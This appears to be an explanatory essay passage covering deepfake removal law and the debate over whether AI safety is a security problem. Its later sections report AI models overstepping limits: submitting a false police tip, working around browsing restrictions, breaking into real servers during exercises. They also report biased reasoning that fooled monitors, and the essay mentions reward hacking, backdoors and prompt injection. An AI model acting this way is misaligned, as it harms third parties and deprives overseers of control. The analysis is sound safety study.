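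The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A valid request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person didn't consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

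Victims don't have to prove that an image is fake, which avoids the weaknesses of detectors, but they have to find the image and ask each platform separately to remove it. The Act regulates the publication of these images, not the generator that makes them. At the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok's account would have posted about 545,000 more sexualised images during the 48 hours X had to deal with the first request. In the UK, Ofcom warned companies in September 2026 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

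### Wrongful removal and free speech

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people would use the Take It Down Act to remove lawful material. Platforms have little time to check a request, the Act doesn't require them to let the person who posted the image respond, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the Act's criminal provisions but not to the removal duty. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

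The incentives favour removal. Suppose a platform thinks a request has a one in ten chance of being valid, and that refusing a valid request would bring a $50,000 penalty. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000. Removing the image costs almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

Supporters can reply that the two mistakes aren't equally serious. A platform can restore a picture it took down wrongly, but nobody can delete every copy of an intimate image once people have saved it. This is a strong argument for removing an image before checking the complaint when a private person complains, but a weaker one for a news photograph of police abusing a prisoner, where two days offline could matter a great deal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, supported the criminal penalties but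 criticised the removal rules as open to misuse. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and add a right of reply and a penalty for knowingly false requests.

The European ban is less likely to cause wrongful removals because it regulates tools instead of individual posts. It doesn't cover cartoons, nudes that don't show an identifiable person, or images made with consent, and it allows uses such as virtual clothes fitting and medical imaging. Overcautious filters could still block some lawful art or health information. Users can take most of those requests to another tool, but the person shown in an abusive image has no comparable alternative.

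Another objection, from Vergnolle, is that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones. This is persuasive for X, which the DSA already required to assess and reduce these risks. But the duty to assess them applies only to very large platforms and search engines, and a small nudification site can also do serious harm.

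## Arguments for and against treating AI safety as a security problem

A fraudster who clones a voice and a company that copies Claude both have aims that a defender can try to predict. Much of AI safety deals with harm that nobody intends, such as a medical model misreading scans from a new machine. People who call AI safety a security problem may mean any of three things:

- Security is *part of* safety. Some of the harm from AI comes through attacks, so anyone who wants to prevent harm has to prevent some attacks.
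- Security is a *precondition* of safety. Nobody can rely on an AI system to avoid harm if an attacker can take it over or switch off its safeguards.
- Safety is *nothing but* security. If developers defended against every attacker, and treated the AI itself as one, there would be no other safety work left to do.

EchoLeak alone shows that security is part of safety, if safety covers any harm AI does to people. Lin and colleagues sort harms by intent, so they would call security and safety separate but related, but that is mostly a disagreement about words. The other two claims affect how developers spend their time.

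### Testing the worst case

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01), and will probably report that the chatbot is safe. But an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can send it repeatedly, and the chatbot may fail nearly every time.

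Security engineers therefore look for the failing case instead of measuring an average. This can help even when there is no attacker. If people send the chatbot 100 million prompts a day, about 100 of them will trigger the failure by accident. But when failures are accidental, the developer can use the average to estimate how much harm to expect, and a milder fault that affects one user in 50 may be more urgent to fix. For accidents, the worst case matters most when a single failure would be disastrous.

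This is a good reason for safety researchers to borrow a method from security, even if they don't believe that every failure is an attack.

### The security mindset

*The Security Mindset* (2008), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes the habit of looking for ways that systems can fail. One of his examples is a toy ant farm sold without ants. The buyer mails in a card with an address, and the company sends a tube of live ants there. Most people are surprised that ants can be mailed, but Schneier noticed that the company would send them to anyone a customer named. Another example is a liquid with a unique code, which owners paint on their valuables so that the police can identify stolen goods. Schneier's idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. A forger uses the same trick by adding a SynthID watermark, which marks images as AI-generated, to a real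 photograph.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, took up the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. An engineer with a security mindset designs the system so that whole groups of attacks can't work. For example, an engineer with only ordinary paranoia encrypts a website's password file and guards the key. A better engineer has the site store only a hash of each password, which is enough to check a log-in. This design relies on fewer assumptions because there is no key to guard. Microsoft's filters on Copilot's outgoing links resemble the encrypted file, while CaMeL, which fixes an assistant's plan before any model reads a stranger's email, is closer to the hash.

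Yudkowsky applies this to AI because a powerful AI system searches a huge number of possible plans for one that achieves its goal. If the best plan exploits a gap in the designers' rules, the search will tend to find that plan, even if the system has no malice. An attacker's search finds the pixel changes that fool a deepfake detector in much the same way. A safeguard should therefore withstand a thorough search even if there are no hackers and every user is honest.

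However, Yudkowsky doesn't treat AI safety as only a security problem. On the website Arbital, he advised developers never to build a system that tries to hurt people and then rely on stopping it. He said they should aim for a system that doesn't look for a way around its restrictions, and keep the restrictions in case they have made a mistake.

### Attacks on safety measures

*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) argues that security has to come first because attackers can defeat safety measures. Even if a developer carefully trains a model to follow human values, an attacker can still manipulate it through its inputs or training data. Qi and colleagues similarly point out that attackers can bypass the content filters on language models. This is the main argument that security is a precondition of safety, and the backdoors that unlocked harmful answers in safety-trained models are good evidence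 for it.

Lin and colleagues also call security a prerequisite for safety, yet they say that a driverless car can be safe without being secure. Both statements can be true only if "safe" means safe under particular conditions, in this case that nobody attacks the car. Security is then a prerequisite for the safety of any system that somebody is likely to attack, which includes every popular chatbot but perhaps not a model that sorts parts inside a locked factory.

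Tallam's examples show that attacks can defeat safety measures, but they don't show that security should always be funded first. Suppose a hospital's model reads a million scans a year and misreads 2,000 because of ordinary faults and 20 because of tampering. Perfect security would prevent about 1 per cent of the errors. For an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can open company files, tampering might cause far more errors than ordinary faults do. Developers therefore need to estimate how often attacks would succeed in their own system.

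Tallam also recommends several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The safeguards that EchoLeak bypassed all relied on detecting something suspicious, whereas a limit on which files Copilot could open would have reduced the damage even when the attack went undetected.

### Failures without an attacker

Lin and colleagues object that unintended failures need different tools from attacks. They list access control, encryption, input checks and secure supply chains as defenses against attackers. Their tools for preventing unintended harm include training on human feedback, confidence thresholds, methods for explaining a model's decisions, and emergency shutdowns. They compare an AI system to a building, which needs both good locks and safe wiring because neither can make up for faults in the other.

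If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose pictures are slightly darker, the AI model that reads them may start to miss fractures. Nobody would have tampered with the model, so access records would look normal and a digital signature would correctly confirm that the file was the original. The hospital would need to notice the drop in accuracy, collect pictures from the new machine and retrain the model.

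A supporter of the security view could reply that a tester who thought like an attacker would have tried darker pictures. That is probably true, but the tester would only have found the fault sooner, and the hospital would still have had to retrain the model. Lin and colleagues agree that some methods serve both safety and security. Other methods can help one and harm the other. For example, an explanation of how the model reached its diagnosis helps a doctor catch a mistake, but may show an attacker which part of the picture to alter.

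According to Lin and colleagues, Qi and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power, where engineers often treat accidents and malicious acts as separate problems and must deal with both. An airline that stopped every hijacker would still need to inspect its engines. This is a strong argument against the claim that safety is only security, but it doesn't count against the claim that safety requires security.

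### How realistic the attackers are

Other critics accept the security approach but think researchers often defend against unrealistic attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations in which an attacker could only make changes too small to see, and found few convincing ones. For example, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

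An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it, because models make mistakes on unaltered inputs too. Even Tau-Anchor, the most robust detector in CivicBench, missed enough unaltered fakes that an attacker who uploaded a few different ones would probably get one past it.

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), where they report that phishers evade a detector by cropping and blurring images. They also stress that a model is usually one part of a larger system. An attacker must also get past the other parts, or may find one of them easier to break, and will compare the cost of each route with the likely gain.

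Researchers can reply that a detector that survives a powerful attacker should also survive weaker attackers making the same kinds of change. Difficult attacks can also become easy once somebody writes the software, as with Cao and colleagues' fast attack on SynthID. But the first argument applies only to the kinds of change tested. A detector may resist every change of 2 grey levels and still miss most clips from an unfamiliar generator, as Tau-Anchor did when its training stopped at 2023.

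Gilmer, Apruzzese and their colleagues want a better threat model, which is also what a security engineer would recommend. Their criticism is a reason to distrust some robustness results, but it has little bearing on whether safety depends on security.

### Whether a model in training is an adversary

Quintin Pope, who works on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue what people intend), rejects the comparison with security more directly in his reply to Yudkowsky, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that security is unusually hard because intelligent opponents look for flaws, and that developers training a network face no such opponent. Training adjusts the network's parameters, and the network doesn't start with hidden aims to protect. An AI could become an adversary later, but then the training has already gone wrong, so developers should concentrate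 on getting the training right.

Pope also doubts that lessons from security carry over to machine learning. One wrong step can ruin a cryptographic program, whereas engineers can often remove or swap a layer of a trained network and lose only some accuracy.

The main reply is that a network can learn to exploit loopholes even when there is no opponent. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Developers call this *reward hacking*, and it can happen without the network wanting anything. Developers still have to ask where their scoring could fail, which is the kind of question Schneier had in mind.

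Pope's argument is strongest against the claim that safety is only a security problem. If training can produce a model that doesn't look for gaps, then some safety work isn't defence against anyone. But even a model with good intentions could be fooled by a stranger's email, so security would still be needed.

### What it costs to suspect everyone

Assuming the worst about every user has serious drawbacks when nearly all of them are honest. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that AI models that report their users will wrongly flag people who are curious or think differently. Dangerous users are rare, as fakes are among political videos, so most people a filter flags will probably be innocent.

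According to the announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions to affect very little traffic, but expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If a small research group was among them, the restrictions could have affected much of its work.

Treating users as possible attackers also reduces their privacy, because a company that looks for patterns of misuse across accounts has to keep and compare what its customers write. Identity checks make anonymous use harder. Keeping a model secret from attackers also keeps it from independent researchers who might find faults.

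These objections apply mainly to controls that judge people. Controls that limit what software can do may be easier on honest users. An accountant who calls the chief executive back on a known number isn't accusing anyone of fraud, and CaMeL works without determining whether the caterer is dishonest. Limits have drawbacks too, since an assistant using CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended one. Such drawbacks affect how much security is worth having, but they don't show that safety is possible without it.

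### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

An incident without a human attacker is a good test of both sides. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions that Claude should not have taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

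In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip, which was marked as spam. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude's instructions had banned actions such as logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

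Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, these events are both security and safety problems. When Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on somebody's server, it was a security problem for the server's owner but a safety problem for Anthropic, because nobody had attacked Claude. Familiar security controls still apply to such events.

| What Claude did | A control that applies | What the control costs or misses |
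|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw | Cut the agent off from the internet | The agent can't do online work |
| Submitted a sensitive form | Allow reading only, or require a person's approval | Slower work, and approvals that people stop reading |
| Reached data that required a fee or an access token | Allow only the services that the task needs | Somebody has to list those services in advance |
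| Got around limits on its browsing tool | Enforce the limits outside the tool, on the network | Useful sites may also be blocked |

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It is also moving its internal agents to more tightly contained systems. New software blocked all of the cases in Anthropic's tests, but this is weak evidence about future cases because Anthropic already knew what the software had to catch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier measure, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

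These controls work even when nobody knows why Claude acted as it did. But isolation doesn't help when the agent is supposed to have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, with some of its usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. An agent that books travel also needs internet access, so its developer has to rely partly on the model to use that access safely.

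Security concerns also made the October report harder to check. Anthropic left out names and details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Why the model didn't stop

"Persistence" describes what Claude did but doesn't explain it. The word also fits the police tip poorly, because no restriction was blocking Claude's task. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented the tip, but it wouldn't explain why the model treated a murder inquiry as a suitable place for an example.

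Researchers have looked harder for the causes of four more serious incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises properly would have prevented all four incidents. For three of them, its researchers reran models from chosen points in the records with altered evidence to see whether they acted differently.

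Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A security log would record a break-in in both cases, but clearer instructions about permitted targets would probably help much more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

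Anthropic calls the fault in Mythos 5 *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The same fault could defeat a security control. Some of Anthropic's new monitors read a model's written reasoning after a run, and in tests they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. A model and its monitor can therefore fail together without an attacker planning it, if the monitor relies on the model's account of events.

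Both Yudkowsky and Pope could find support in these incidents. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and found routes that the designers hadn't foreseen, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between agents, and some of the models tried to stop the task, so they resembled reckless employees more than enemies. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate.

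The incidents also weaken the claim that security is always a precondition of safety. Either proper isolation or a model that stopped would have prevented the break-ins, so safety didn't strictly depend on isolation. Safety depends more on security when there is an attacker, who can keep working on a well-behaved model until it misbehaves.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement. Better isolation couldn't have changed how the models reasoned, so safety must involve more than security. However, the newer models still need isolation because their rate is still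 about 30 per cent.
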